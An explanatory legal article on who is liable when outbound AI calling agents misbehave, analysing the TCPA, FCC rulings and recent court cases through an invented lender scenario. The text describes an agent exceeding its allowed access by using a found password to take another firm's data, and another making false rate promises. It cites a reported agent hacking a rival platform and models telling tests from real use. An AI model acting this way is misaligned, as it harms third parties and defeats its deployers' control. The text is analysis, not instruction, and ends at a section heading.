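# Who is liable when an AI agent built on another company's model misbehaves

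## The parties behind an outbound AI agent and the ways the law can reach them

An outbound AI agent is software that starts contact with people by phone, text or email and decides for itself what to say or do next. A lender might use one to offer loans, or a clinic to remind patients about appointments. The business that uses the agent, called the deployer, has usually not trained the model inside it. It buys the agent from a platform vendor, which builds a language model into a calling or messaging product and pays a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to the model. If the agent does something unlawful or harmful that none of these companies wanted, a claimant cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The claimant has to bring a claim against one or more of the deployer, the vendor and the model provider.

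These products are already in heavy use. OpenAI (2026) reports in a customer story that Retell AI, a platform vendor, was handling more than 100 million calls a month by September 2026, up from 30 million early in the year. The total includes support lines as well as outbound calls. Retell has about 4,000 business customers, so each averages roughly 25,000 calls a month. OpenAI's models generate the responses on 80% of the calls.

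### Who controls what

The deployer normally supplies the phone number for an outbound call. *Batch calling*, the manual for a bulk-dialling feature from the vendor ElevenLabs, describes how the customer uploads a spreadsheet of recipients, picks the agent and the number to call from, and sets the time. If the agent's settings allow it, the spreadsheet can include a different system prompt (the instructions the model reads before a conversation starts) for each recipient. ElevenLabs also tells customers in the manual to make sure that their campaigns comply with telephone law, though whether that instruction shifts any liability is a separate question.

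The next party is the telephone company that places the call. In Deepgram's *Build an Outbound Telephony Agent*, a guide for programmers, the customer's system sends the agent's server a phone number and some background on the person. The server then sends a request to Twilio, a telephony company, which dials the number.

Once someone picks up a call on Retell's platform, as OpenAI describes it, Retell's software runs the audio, tracks the conversation and manages when the agent speaks. The model generates each response from the customer's instructions and the conversation so far. If something has to happen outside the conversation, such as booking an appointment, the model can only request it by naming one of the tools available to it, and Retell's software carries out the request through its connections to the customer's systems. So if an agent of this design phones a stranger, a model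 has generated text requesting the call, a vendor's software has acted on that text, and a carrier has dialled. It is not obvious which of these counts as making the call.

The customer often picks the model too. ElevenLabs lets customers choose a language model or bring their own, and supplies the speech recognition, synthetic voice and turn-taking. One agent may contain two language models. In an October 2026 release, Retell AI (2026) used one model for conversation and another, chosen by the customer, for lookups and bookings. The conversation model then generates the wording used to report the result. A cloud company can also come between the agent platform and the model's developer. Retell, for example, reaches OpenAI's models through Amazon and Microsoft as well as directly.

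The carrier has a narrower role. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone service, already requires the carrier where a call originates to know its customers and exercise due diligence against illegal traffic. The FCC thinks some carriers are not doing enough.

The usual split looks roughly like this, though products and contracts vary.

| Party | What it controls | What it is badly placed to know |
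|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, the model's built-in safeguards, the terms of access | Whom a given business calls, with which tools and why |
| Platform vendor | The software that runs the call, the tools it can carry out, the default settings and logs | Flaws that training left in the model; whether the people on a customer's list agreed to the calls |
| Deployer | The goal, the system prompt, the contact list, the connected systems, the review of calls | The model's known ways of failing |
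| Telephone carrier | Which customers it accepts, which traffic it blocks | The agent's instructions |
| Person called | Whether to agree to calls, and whether to withdraw that agreement | Almost everything behind the voice |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture of the system. The company that trained the model knows its limitations but not how businesses will use it, and those businesses may never hear about the limitations. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate what will go wrong once somebody has combined the model with particular tools in a particular setting.

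Different sources use different names for these roles, which causes confusion. US bills usually call the model provider the "developer". The EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. Reed and colleagues call the business at the end of the chain the "user".

### One lender, one agent, four unwanted acts

Take an invented case. A lender buys a calling agent from a platform vendor, which runs it on a third company's model. The lender uploads a list of people who have agreed to such calls, writes the instructions and sets the goal, which is to sell loans. In one month the agent makes 100,000 calls. Most go as planned, but the agent also does four things that nobody at any of the three companies intended:

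- **Act A.** It calls 2,000 people twice each after they have asked it, in their own words, to stop calling.
- **Act B.** It promises a rate that the lender does not offer.
- **Act C.** It phones people who were not on the list.
- **Act D.** It uses a password it has found to take contact data from another firm's computer system.

Act A accounts for 4,000 calls, or 4% of the month's total, and its cause could lie at any level of the chain. The model may have failed to recognize "I've had enough of these" as a request to stop. Or the model may have recognized it, but the vendor's software recorded a refusal only when the person used a set phrase. Or the software may have recorded the refusal, but the lender never connected the record of refusals to the next day's call list. The people who got the calls could not tell which of these happened, and the companies might struggle to as well.

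Act B could have come from the model's own invention, an old rate sheet in the lender's prompt, or an error a talking model made when rephrasing what a second model had looked up. A model that can only talk could not have done either Act C or Act D. Somebody gave this agent a way to dial numbers of its own choosing or add names to the list, and a tool that reaches other firms' systems, such as a web browser. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal of such a system, which a human sets, from the means, which the system works out. Here, more names meant more chances to sell a loan, and the password gave access to names.

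Each of the four acts resembles a reported or alleged case. Richards (2026), in *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice*, reported on a class action that accuses Credit One Bank of using a recorded or AI voice to call people who were not its customers, and of continuing after they asked it to stop. The alleged conduct looks a good deal like acts A and C. For act B, Gardhouse and colleagues describe an office vending machine that Anthropic gave its model Claude to run. They recount that Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and that a later version, at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a PlayStation 5. For act D, Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself.

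The case leaves open how carefully each company tested and watched the agent. Some kinds of liability turn on that and others ignore it.

### Two meanings of "unforeseen"

Nobody at the three companies predicted any of the four acts, and the same is true of most accidents. Where foreseeability matters, though, courts mostly consider whether anybody could have predicted conduct of that kind, rather than whether anybody did. Owen (2009), writing on American tort law, describes foreseeability in terms of the kind of harm, hazard and person at risk. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers whose statements do not bind the courts, takes a similar view of English law. It thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for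 harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) illustrates the reasoning with a borrowed example. Two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Neither had to foresee the specific crash to be negligent.

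There is a practical reason for this. People take precautions against kinds of trouble. A lender that has someone check transcripts for refusals is protected against a thousand phrasings that it never thought of, and one that keeps passwords out of the agent's reach need not guess which system the agent would have entered. There is also a reason of incentive. If a company were liable only for the exact sequence of events it had predicted, then the less predictable its product, the safer it would be in court. Abungu worries about just this, that an agent's autonomy could become a shield for the company that built it. (Abungu's own proposals concern personal injury, which none of the four acts involves.)

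A "kind" can be defined broadly or narrowly. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. In act D, the other firm would say that an agent with a sales goal and broad access took data it had no right to. The defendants would say that this particular agent came across this particular password and worked out, by steps nobody has reconstructed, that it opened that system. Both descriptions are accurate, so much of the argument will be about which one the court should adopt.

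Evidence about how agents behave weakens that argument. OpenAI reports that the best model in Retell's own October 2026 benchmark scored 89.7% on following instructions. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so the remaining tenth is not a failure rate for ordinary calls. Still, a vendor that has seen the score knows that its agents sometimes break their instructions, even if it cannot predict which ones they will break.

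Some evidence suggests that AI failures can be hard to foresee. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Reed and colleagues also report legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many and perhaps most AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, replies in effect that foreseeability depends largely on how diligently an AI's creators looked for problems, and that they currently have little incentive to look. That seems right, so the useful test covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know.

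### The basic kinds of liability

Direct liability is liability for one's own act. A company that places an unlawful call is directly liable for it, even if others helped. Acts A and C test this route because a court applying the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), the main US law on robocalls, may have to decide who made a call that no human chose to make.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for what another did because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault. The standard example is an employer being liable for an employee's mistake at work. Act B is the hardest case for this rule. A lender would ordinarily be liable for a salesperson who quoted the wrong rate, but software is neither an employee nor a person, so a court would need another legal basis to hold the lender liable, and might not find one. Acts A and C raise the issue between companies,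 since the lender may be liable for what its vendor did.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. This is hard in Act D because the other firm never dealt with the lender, the vendor or the model provider, yet it must show that at least one of them should have guarded against this kind of intrusion. Act B is a borderline case for negligence because a borrower who relied on the promised rate has lost only money. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main legal basis for governing general-purpose models, although the literature has largely preferred other approaches.

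Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how much care it took. The law on defective products is partly strict, and act D raises the question of whether a model, or an agent built on one, can count as a defective product. A statute can also set a fixed sum for each violation, owed without proof of a loss. For act A, a court would multiply that sum by as many as 4,000 calls.

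Where joint and several liability applies, the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several liable companies, and that company must then pursue the others for their shares. Suppose act D costs the other firm $1 million, and a court holds all three companies liable but assigns 70% of the responsibility to the vendor, which has since gone bankrupt. The lender or the model provider could then owe the full $1 million, including the $700,000 that can't be recovered from the vendor. How the companies divide a loss among themselves depends heavily on their contracts, and the firm harmed by act D is not a party to those.

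## When an AI-voiced call breaks the US telephone law

The first US law to check for a calling agent is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), because it sets fixed damages for each unlawful call, mostly regardless of why the call happened. It is codified at 47 U.S.C. § 227, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. Subsection (b) restricts calls based on the technology used to make them. Subsection (c) protects people who do not want sales calls, whether a human or a machine makes them.

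### The two bans and their price

Under subsection (b), nobody may call a person's cellphone with an artificial or prerecorded voice without that person's prior express consent. Emergency calls are exempt. A similar rule covers home landlines, although the FCC can exempt whole classes of landline calls. Subsection (b) also restricts autodialers, which the statute defines as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator and then dial them. A lender working from its own customer list is probably not using an autodialer, but it still needs consent if it calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice.

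A person who gets an unlawful call can sue for their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. They normally claim the fixed sum because few lose more than $500. If the court finds that the defendant broke the rule "willfully or knowingly", it may award up to three times as much, or $1,500 a call. Subsection (b) contains no defence of reasonable care, so even if the lender had tested its agent carefully, it would owe $500 for each call without consent, assuming it counts as the caller.

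Subsection (c) is less strict. The FCC's rules under it protect people on the national do-not-call registry and require telemarketers to keep their own lists of people who have told them to stop. But a person can sue only after more than one unlawful call within 12 months, and a company can defend itself by showing that it took due care to set up and follow reasonable procedures against such calls. Congress added that nothing in subsection (c) permits a call that subsection (b) prohibits, so this defense does not apply to a claim about an artificial voice under subsection (b).

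| | Subsection (b): artificial or recorded voice | Subsection (c): do-not-call rules |
|---|---|---|
| Calls needed before a person can sue | One | More than one in 12 months |
| Damages per violation | $500, or actual loss if greater | Up to $500, or actual loss if greater |
| If willful or knowing | Up to three times as much | Up to three times as much |
| Defence of reasonable care | No | Yes |

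If none of the 2,000 people in act A still consented, the damages for the two calls to each of them come to $2 million at $500 a call, or $6 million at $1,500. The lower figure averages $20 across all 100,000 calls the agent made that month. Each person could claim only $1,000 before any increase, which is hardly worth a lawsuit, so these cases tend to reach court as class actions.

Consent is a simpler question in Act C because the strangers the agent phoned had never given it. A single call to each is therefore enough for a claim under subsection (b), but a stranger it phoned only once has no claim under subsection (c).

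### When someone takes consent back

The people in act A had agreed to the calls at first, and subsection (b) contains no rule on how to withdraw consent to a voice call, but the FCC has made one. The version it adopted in 2024 lets people withdraw consent by any reasonable method that clearly expresses the wish, and callers must comply within a reasonable time of no more than ten business days. Most human listeners would understand "I've had enough of these" as a refusal. A vendor whose software records a refusal only when the person says a set phrase therefore applies a narrower test than the rule allows.

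If a quarter of the 4,000 calls came within the ten days and a court excused them, the $2 million would fall to $1.5 million. The claimants would reply that ten days is a maximum, and that a reasonable time is much shorter for software that can update a list in seconds.

The FCC has delayed only one part of the rule, until January 31, 2027, according to Orrick's *FCC extends robocall consent revocation rule waiver to January 2027* (2026). That part would make a refusal of one kind of message apply to every later call or text from the same business, even on an unrelated subject. The American Bankers Association and the National Consumer Law Center had jointly asked for more time, according to the FCC (2026) order. Until the delayed part takes effect, the lender might still lawfully send an automated payment reminder to someone who has refused its sales calls. The delay does not protect the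 lender in act A, because the agent kept selling the same loans.

### Whether a misread refusal can be "knowing"

The difference between $2 million and $6 million depends on the words "willfully or knowingly", which subsection (b) leaves undefined. They describe the defendant's state of mind, and the agent cannot be a defendant. A court would have to find that someone at a company had the knowledge, or treat whatever the software registered as the company's knowledge. A business is generally treated as knowing what its staff learn on the job, and claimants would want the same rule for software doing that job. One objection is that the rule for staff requires a person who knows something.

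Whether the lender owes more than $500 a call would depend largely on how the refusal was missed. If the model misclassified the refusal as small talk and the only record is a transcript nobody opened, the lender could have found out but did not know. In that case $500 looks like the right figure, unless the lender was deliberately avoiding the transcripts. If instead the vendor's software dropped any refusal that lacked the set phrase, the vendor's engineers knew how their filter worked but not whose refusals it had dropped, and the lender may have known neither. The lender's position is worst if the refusals reached its own records and it never matched them to the next day's call list, because it would then have to argue that it did not know what was in its own files.

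The lender can also learn of the problem partway through the calls. If its staff receive complaints after the first 1,000 calls and leave the agent running, the remaining 3,000 calls could add $4.5 million to the $500,000 owed for the first 1,000.

Separately from private suits, the FCC can fine violators, and it can add up to $10,000 to the penalty where someone acted "with the intent to cause such violation". Congress did not use that phrase in the private claim, which suggests that "knowingly" requires something less than deliberate lawbreaking. It is still unclear whether a company must know only that the person had refused, or also that the law forbade the call. A court may increase the award but does not have to, so a judge who finds only limited knowledge can leave it at $500.

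### What the FCC decided about AI voices

These sums depend on the agent's voice being "artificial", which the statute also leaves undefined. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in a clone of President Biden's voice, suggesting that they skip the state's primary. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling released on February 8, confirmed that the TCPA's restrictions cover current AI technologies that generate human voices.

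The FCC reasoned that a cloned or synthetic voice is artificial because no person is speaking. It also relied on its 2020 ruling about soundboards, systems in which a human operator listens to the call and answers by choosing recorded clips. That ruling held that a live operator did not take the call outside the ban, and in 2024 the FCC applied the same logic to AI that interacts with the person called. It expressly refused to exempt technology claimed to be as good as a live agent. The 2024 ruling therefore covers the lender's agent as well as the cloned politician's voice that made headlines.

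The FCC noted that no commenter opposed these conclusions, so nobody had put the case for conversational agents to it before it decided.

Besides getting consent, the caller must identify the business responsible at the start of the message, and a sales call must include a way to opt out. The FCC's rules also require written consent for sales calls, but one appeals court has since rejected that requirement.

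The ruling did not ban AI calls, although some press coverage suggested it did. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's note from the following day, says these calls remain legal subject to the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls. Using AI to write text does not by itself require consent, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC rules voice cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024). By the FCC's reasoning, a human employee who reads a model's words aloud is not using an artificial voice. That employee could repeat the false interest rate from act B without breaking subsection (b), though other laws might apply.

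In August 2024 the FCC went further with a proposal under the same title. The FCC says the proposal would define AI-generated calls, require more transparency about them and protect beneficial uses of the technology. According to *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), callers would have to mention AI-generated content when asking for consent, and the proposal extended to autodialed texts. The comment period closed on October 25, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. If none has, the FCC's existing rules require the lender's agent to name the lender but do not specifically require it to disclose that the voice is an AI's.

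### Courts no longer have to follow the FCC

For years, parties to private TCPA suits often treated the FCC's interpretations as effectively binding, as Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"* (2026) recounts. One reason was the Hobbs Act, which sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the federal appeals courts. Many trial judges concluded that they had to accept any FCC order those courts had not overturned.

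The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three on June 20, 2025. It held that district courts in civil enforcement cases must interpret a statute for themselves, while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the Court had ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. So a judge hearing the claims over act A could follow the FCC's 2024 ruling if it was persuasive, but would not be bound by it.

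In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found for a Texas pest-control company that a customer had sued over prerecorded calls. The customer, Radley Bradford, had put a cellphone number on a service agreement so that the company could get in touch. The company called to schedule "renewal inspections", and Bradford booked inspections and renewed the plan four times before suing over the lack of written consent. According to TCPAWorld's *WRITTEN CONSENT?* (2026), the court began with the statute, which requires "prior express consent" but does not include the word "written". It then consulted a 1990 law dictionary, in which express consent could be spoken or written.

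The court thereby discarded the FCC's distinction between sales calls, which needed written consent, and informational calls, which needed only oral consent. Nixon Peabody's *Fifth Circuit holds the TCPA does not require prior express written consent* (2026) points out that the written-consent rule came from the FCC, not Congress. In those three states, a borrower who told the lender "yes, call me about loans" may therefore have consented, if the lender can prove it. The decision is much less useful for act A, because the court counted it against Bradford that the customer had never asked the company to stop, whereas all 2,000 people in act A did ask.

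In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, a case about a video with a recorded voice that the committee had texted to Jacob Howard. His phone downloaded the file automatically, but the recording would not play until he pressed a button. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA* (2026) explains that the text counted as a call, but that sending it did not amount to initiating a call with a recorded voice. Backman and Taub (2026), in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback*, read the decision to mean that the ban on recorded voices applies only when a call *begins* with the recording. On their account, the court thought Congress was concerned about people answering the phone and immediately hearing a robot.

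That interpretation suggests that a lender could avoid the ban by having a person say hello and hand over to the agent ten seconds later. This might work in the Ninth Circuit, but *Howard* is weak support for it, because a video that the recipient chooses to play is very different from a machine taking over a conversation. The lender's agent opened its own calls, so acts A and C fall within the ban even on the narrow view of *Howard*.

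### Whether a live AI voice is "artificial"

With the FCC's ruling no longer binding, a defendant can argue afresh that an agent that listens and replies is neither "prerecorded" nor "artificial". The first half of that argument is strong. A reply that the model composes during the call did not exist beforehand, so nobody could have recorded it. (A stock greeting that the vendor's software plays at the start would be another matter.)

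The second half is harder. The defendant would probably argue that in 1991 an artificial voice meant a machine reciting a fixed message to someone who could not answer back. A modern agent takes questions and, when it works properly, accepts a refusal, so it is closer to a human salesperson than to a tape. The landline provision slightly supports this argument because it concerns using such a voice "to deliver a message".

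But those words are missing from the cellphone provision, which covers any call using an artificial voice. Congress also wrote "artificial *or* prerecorded", and "artificial" would add little to "prerecorded" if it covered only fixed recordings. The method that the Fifth Circuit used in *Bradford* helped the business in that case, but it would probably hurt a business that uses an AI voice. A judge who looked up "artificial" in a 1990 dictionary would find something close to "made by people, not natural", which describes synthetic speech well, even in a fluent conversation.

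The FCC quotes the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Trim v. Reward Zone*, which described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice "originated by artificial intelligence". The court did not need to decide whether a talking AI counts as an artificial voice, because the plaintiff had received silent text messages and argued that they contained a "voice". The remark is still a fair indication of how that court would approach the question.

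The argument looks weak for calls to cellphones, and a business would be unwise to rely on it to skip consent. The class action against Credit One Bank could test it, but if the voice was an ordinary recording, the court will have no reason to decide whether the law covers an AI voice generated live.

### If the agent sends texts instead

If the lender's agent had sent its 4,000 unwanted messages by text, subsection (b) would do little for the recipients, because a plain text has no voice and software working through a customer list is probably not an autodialer. They would have to rely mainly on subsection (c), and whether they could sue under it now depends on where they filed.

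On July 14, 2026, in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, the Seventh Circuit decided that a text is not a "telephone call" in private do-not-call suits. The court did not consider itself bound by the FCC, which had extended the registry's protection to texts. The ruling binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, where a lender that ignored 4,000 refusals might owe $2 million in private federal damages if its AI agent called, but nothing if the agent texted. Congress is unlikely to have wanted that result, though it passed the law in 1991, before anyone was sending marketing texts.

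Lawyers disagree about how serious the conflict between the courts is. Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not 'Telephone Calls' Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) lists contrary holdings from the First, Second, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits. The National Law Review argues in effect that *Howard* and *Steidinger* don't directly conflict, because *Howard* interpreted subsection (b), which is worded differently. That seems right for those two cases. A more direct conflict could come from the Eleventh Circuit, where an appeal about texts, *Radvansky v. Kendo Holdings*, was pending when Fox Rothschild's lawyers wrote *Courts divided over whether text messages are telephone calls under TCPA*. They expect the Supreme Court to take up the issue eventually.

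A petition to the FCC could also bring texts back under subsection (b). In May 2026 Joe Shields asked the agency to declare that a system is an autodialer if a person's only role is to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. Even if the FCC agrees, a district court could still disagree under *McLaughlin*.

### The request to exempt political calls

The statute lets the FCC exempt some calls to cellphones from the consent requirement, which is a firmer power than interpreting the law. On August 31, 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to use that power. If granted, the petition would allow noncommercial political calls to cellphones in an artificial or prerecorded voice, including an AI-generated one, without prior consent, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

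The group argues that automated calls would help political organizations reach more voters in more languages and would improve polling. It also points out that unsolicited automated political calls to landlines are already legal (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). Callers would have to let people opt out and could phone each person no more than three times in 30 days. The statute requires any such exemption to limit how often a caller may phone the same person.

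Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The National Consumer Law Center also objected, and *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the center's concern about deepfakes of recognizable voices. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that a conversational agent could make false promises about a candidate, the political version of act B.

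Supporters can answer that laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the change could weaken a major deterrent. Two cases give this view some support. A jury acquitted the consultant behind the fake Biden calls of criminal voter suppression, but the consultant still faced fines and civil damages under federal law. Two men behind deceptive calls to voters in 2020 had to pay about $5.1 million for TCPA violations. Proving that a caller lacked consent is easier than proving the caller's intent.

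The petition was still pending on October 20, 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed. Even approval would not help the lender, because the exemption would cover only noncommercial political calls.

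## Whether the deployer, the calling platform or the model provider counts as the caller

A court can award TCPA damages only against whoever made the unlawful call or someone legally responsible for the caller. The statute forbids anyone to "make" an artificial-voice call to a cellphone without consent, or to "initiate" one to a home landline, but it defines neither verb. That hardly mattered when a person dialled the number, but a call from the lender's AI agent depends on several companies, and each can argue that another made it.

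### The FCC's test

The FCC took up the question because of telemarketing calls for satellite television. Philip Charvat had received 30 calls, 27 of them recorded, from independent retailers selling EchoStar's service. Four states were suing DISH Network, which had taken over the service, over similar calls. They argued that DISH had initiated those calls because no retailer would have phoned anybody without DISH's money. The FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013) rejected that reading of "initiated" as too broad, because it would cover almost anyone whose involvement was necessary for the call to happen.

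The FCC concluded that a company initiates a call "when it takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". Having some role in causing the call is not enough. The FCC accepted that a seller might still be involved enough in a specific call to be directly liable for it, for example by giving "specific and comprehensive instructions as to timing and the manner of the call". A seller that did not initiate a call may instead be vicariously liable for it under agency law.

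In 2015 the FCC built this exception into the test. A court considers all the circumstances to decide who physically placed the call, and whether anyone else was so involved that the law should treat them as having initiated it. One call can therefore have more than one caller. The FCC then applied the test to three phone apps:

- **YouMail** texted an automatic reply to people who left its user a voicemail. The user decided whether to send replies, which callers got them and most of what they said. The user was the caller.
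- **TextMe** let users invite friends to the app. TextMe wrote the invitation, but the user had to press a button, choose the friends and press another button to send. The user was again the caller, although the FCC called TextMe's control of the wording "a reason for concern".
- **Glide**, according to one commenter, texted an advertisement for itself to everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. On those facts, Glide was the caller.

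The app company's system sent the text in all three cases, so the FCC must have considered more than who owned the machine. It reasoned that TextMe's users had in effect programmed the dialer by their choices. The choices of whether to send a text and to whom seem to have mattered most. TextMe is the most useful precedent for a model provider because the company wrote the entire message and still was not the caller.

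The FCC listed other relevant facts, including whether a platform helps its customers disguise their numbers and whether it has "knowingly allowed" them to use it unlawfully. In 1992 the FCC had already tied liability to a high degree of involvement, or to actual notice of illegal use and a failure to prevent it.

### Whether the test survives

After *McLaughlin*, trial courts no longer have to follow any of this. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicts that defendants will reopen the question of who makes a call. They can point out that "so involved" is not in the statute, and argue that only the company that physically placed the call should be liable.

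A fresh reading may not help them, though. Courts have defined "initiate" as to begin or set going, and "make" as to cause to happen, according to a discussion on JD Supra. A lender that uploads a list and schedules a campaign has plainly set the calls going, no matter whose server dials. But according to the same discussion, "make", the verb in the cellphone provision, is somewhat narrower because it implies a completed call.

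A model provider has a better argument from *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit's 2026 decision about a texted video. According to the *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the court held that the voice provisions regulate only how someone makes or initiates a call. A model that supplies replies once somebody has picked up operates mostly after the call has been initiated. The argument is weaker if the model also generates the agent's opening line, and weaker still if the model's output triggered the call.

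Courts will probably keep treating the FCC's test as persuasive guidance, since they need some way to divide responsibility among the companies in a chain and nobody has offered an obviously better one. But the two most useful court rulings predate *McLaughlin*, so a later judge may give less weight to their reliance on the FCC.

### The fake Biden calls

The fake Biden calls of January 2024 involved a chain of parties nearly as long as the lender's. According to the New Hampshire federal district court's *Order* (2025), the political consultant Steve Kramer gave a script to an associate, who used AI to turn it into a recording in the president's voice. Kramer then arranged for Voice Broadcasting to send the recording to about 25,000 numbers. The caller ID falsely showed the number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former leader of the state Democratic Party. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of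 an affiliate, Life Corporation, and the carrier Lingo Telecom put thousands of the calls onto the network. The FCC counted 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening.

The FCC proposed a $6 million penalty against Kramer in May 2024 and imposed it that September. It proposed $2 million against Lingo, which settled for $1 million and a compliance plan. Neither penalty depended on who counted as having made the calls under the TCPA. Kramer's was for the false caller ID, under a different statute, and Lingo's was for vouching for a number it had not verified.

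That left the question to a private suit by the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters. They sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo, but not the supplier of the AI voice software, which was the nearest equivalent to a model provider. Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they had not initiated the calls.

The court refused on March 26, 2025. It assumed, without deciding, that neither company had physically placed the calls, and looked instead at how involved they were, according to the National Law Review's *NEW HAMPSHIRE DEEPFAKE SCANDAL TCPA LAWSUIT* (2025). Voice Broadcasting had suggested adding a closing line that told people how to opt out of future calls, and the line gave Sullivan's personal number. In the court's view, this strongly implied that the company knew what the message said. The court explained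 that platforms could not simply "blame their customers" and that the two companies might be liable depending on what they knew and did. It had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so it did not find that either company was a caller.

It never had to. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo the same day, permanently and without costs, as the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) records. Voice Broadcasting and Life settled in May. Under the court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) they paid no damages but had to staff a compliance team, check that each customer was entitled to its caller ID, and have a person listen to every recorded message before a campaign went out. Kramer never appeared. Later in 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, including the TCPA claim, according to the League of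 Women Voters. The court awarded each of the three voters $7,500, The Center Square reported. Kramer refused to pay the $22,500, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

The case is a warning to platforms that know what their customers are sending, but it is harder to apply to conduct nobody intended. Voice Broadcasting had a fixed recording that an employee could have checked in under a minute. The lender's vendor has no recording to check in advance, because the model composes its sentences during the call. The review in the settlement would catch another call that imitated a president's voice, but would miss all four of the lender's problems. To catch those, a vendor would have to check the customer's instructions before the calls and a sample of the calls afterwards.

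### When the customer blames the platform

Dyck-O'Neal, a debt collector, hired a company called VoApps to drop recorded messages directly into people's voicemail. When Karen Saunders sued, Dyck-O'Neal argued that it could not be liable for messages that VoApps had left. A federal court in Michigan rejected that argument in *Saunders v. Dyck-O'Neal* in February 2025.

The collector, Dyck-O'Neal, supplied the phone numbers, the caller ID, and the day and time of the messages, and selected the recording, according to *NOT MINIMAL*, a post on TCPAWorld, a blog run by defence lawyers. Its contract described VoApps as a "passive conduit". The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order* notes that Dyck-O'Neal also uploaded a new campaign on each day it wanted calls made. The court held that Dyck-O'Neal could be liable as the party that initiated the messages,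 or alternatively through its control over VoApps.

The lender did nearly all of this when it uploaded its spreadsheet, picked the number to call from and set the time. Unlike Dyck-O'Neal, it chose only the goal and the instructions, not the exact words. That difference probably doesn't help it much. The FCC treated TextMe's users as the callers because they chose the recipients and decided to send the invitations, even though they didn't write them. The lender is therefore likely to be a caller, and perhaps the only one, for ordinary calls to people on its list.

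The same goes for act A, in which the agent kept calling 2,000 listed people after they had refused. As the FCC pointed out in 2013, its rules make the business being advertised liable for any failure to honor do-not-call requests, even if someone else keeps the record of them. That would cover refusals lost by the software of the lender's vendor. The rule belongs to subsection (c), so the lender could still try the defence of reasonable care.

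"Passive conduit" is a poor description of a vendor that supplies the voice, manages the conversation and sets the default for what counts as a refusal. Its filter also has some effect on who gets called, because it determines who stays on the list. The people in act A could therefore argue that the vendor was a second caller, though the argument would be weak if the lender could have changed the filter and chose not to.

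Platforms can sometimes also defend themselves under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. TCPAWorld mentions that a different voicemail company escaped TCPA liability this way. The defence suits a company that passes on a customer's recording, but a model provider would find it harder to use because the model composes the words.

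### Suing the model provider, or only the lender

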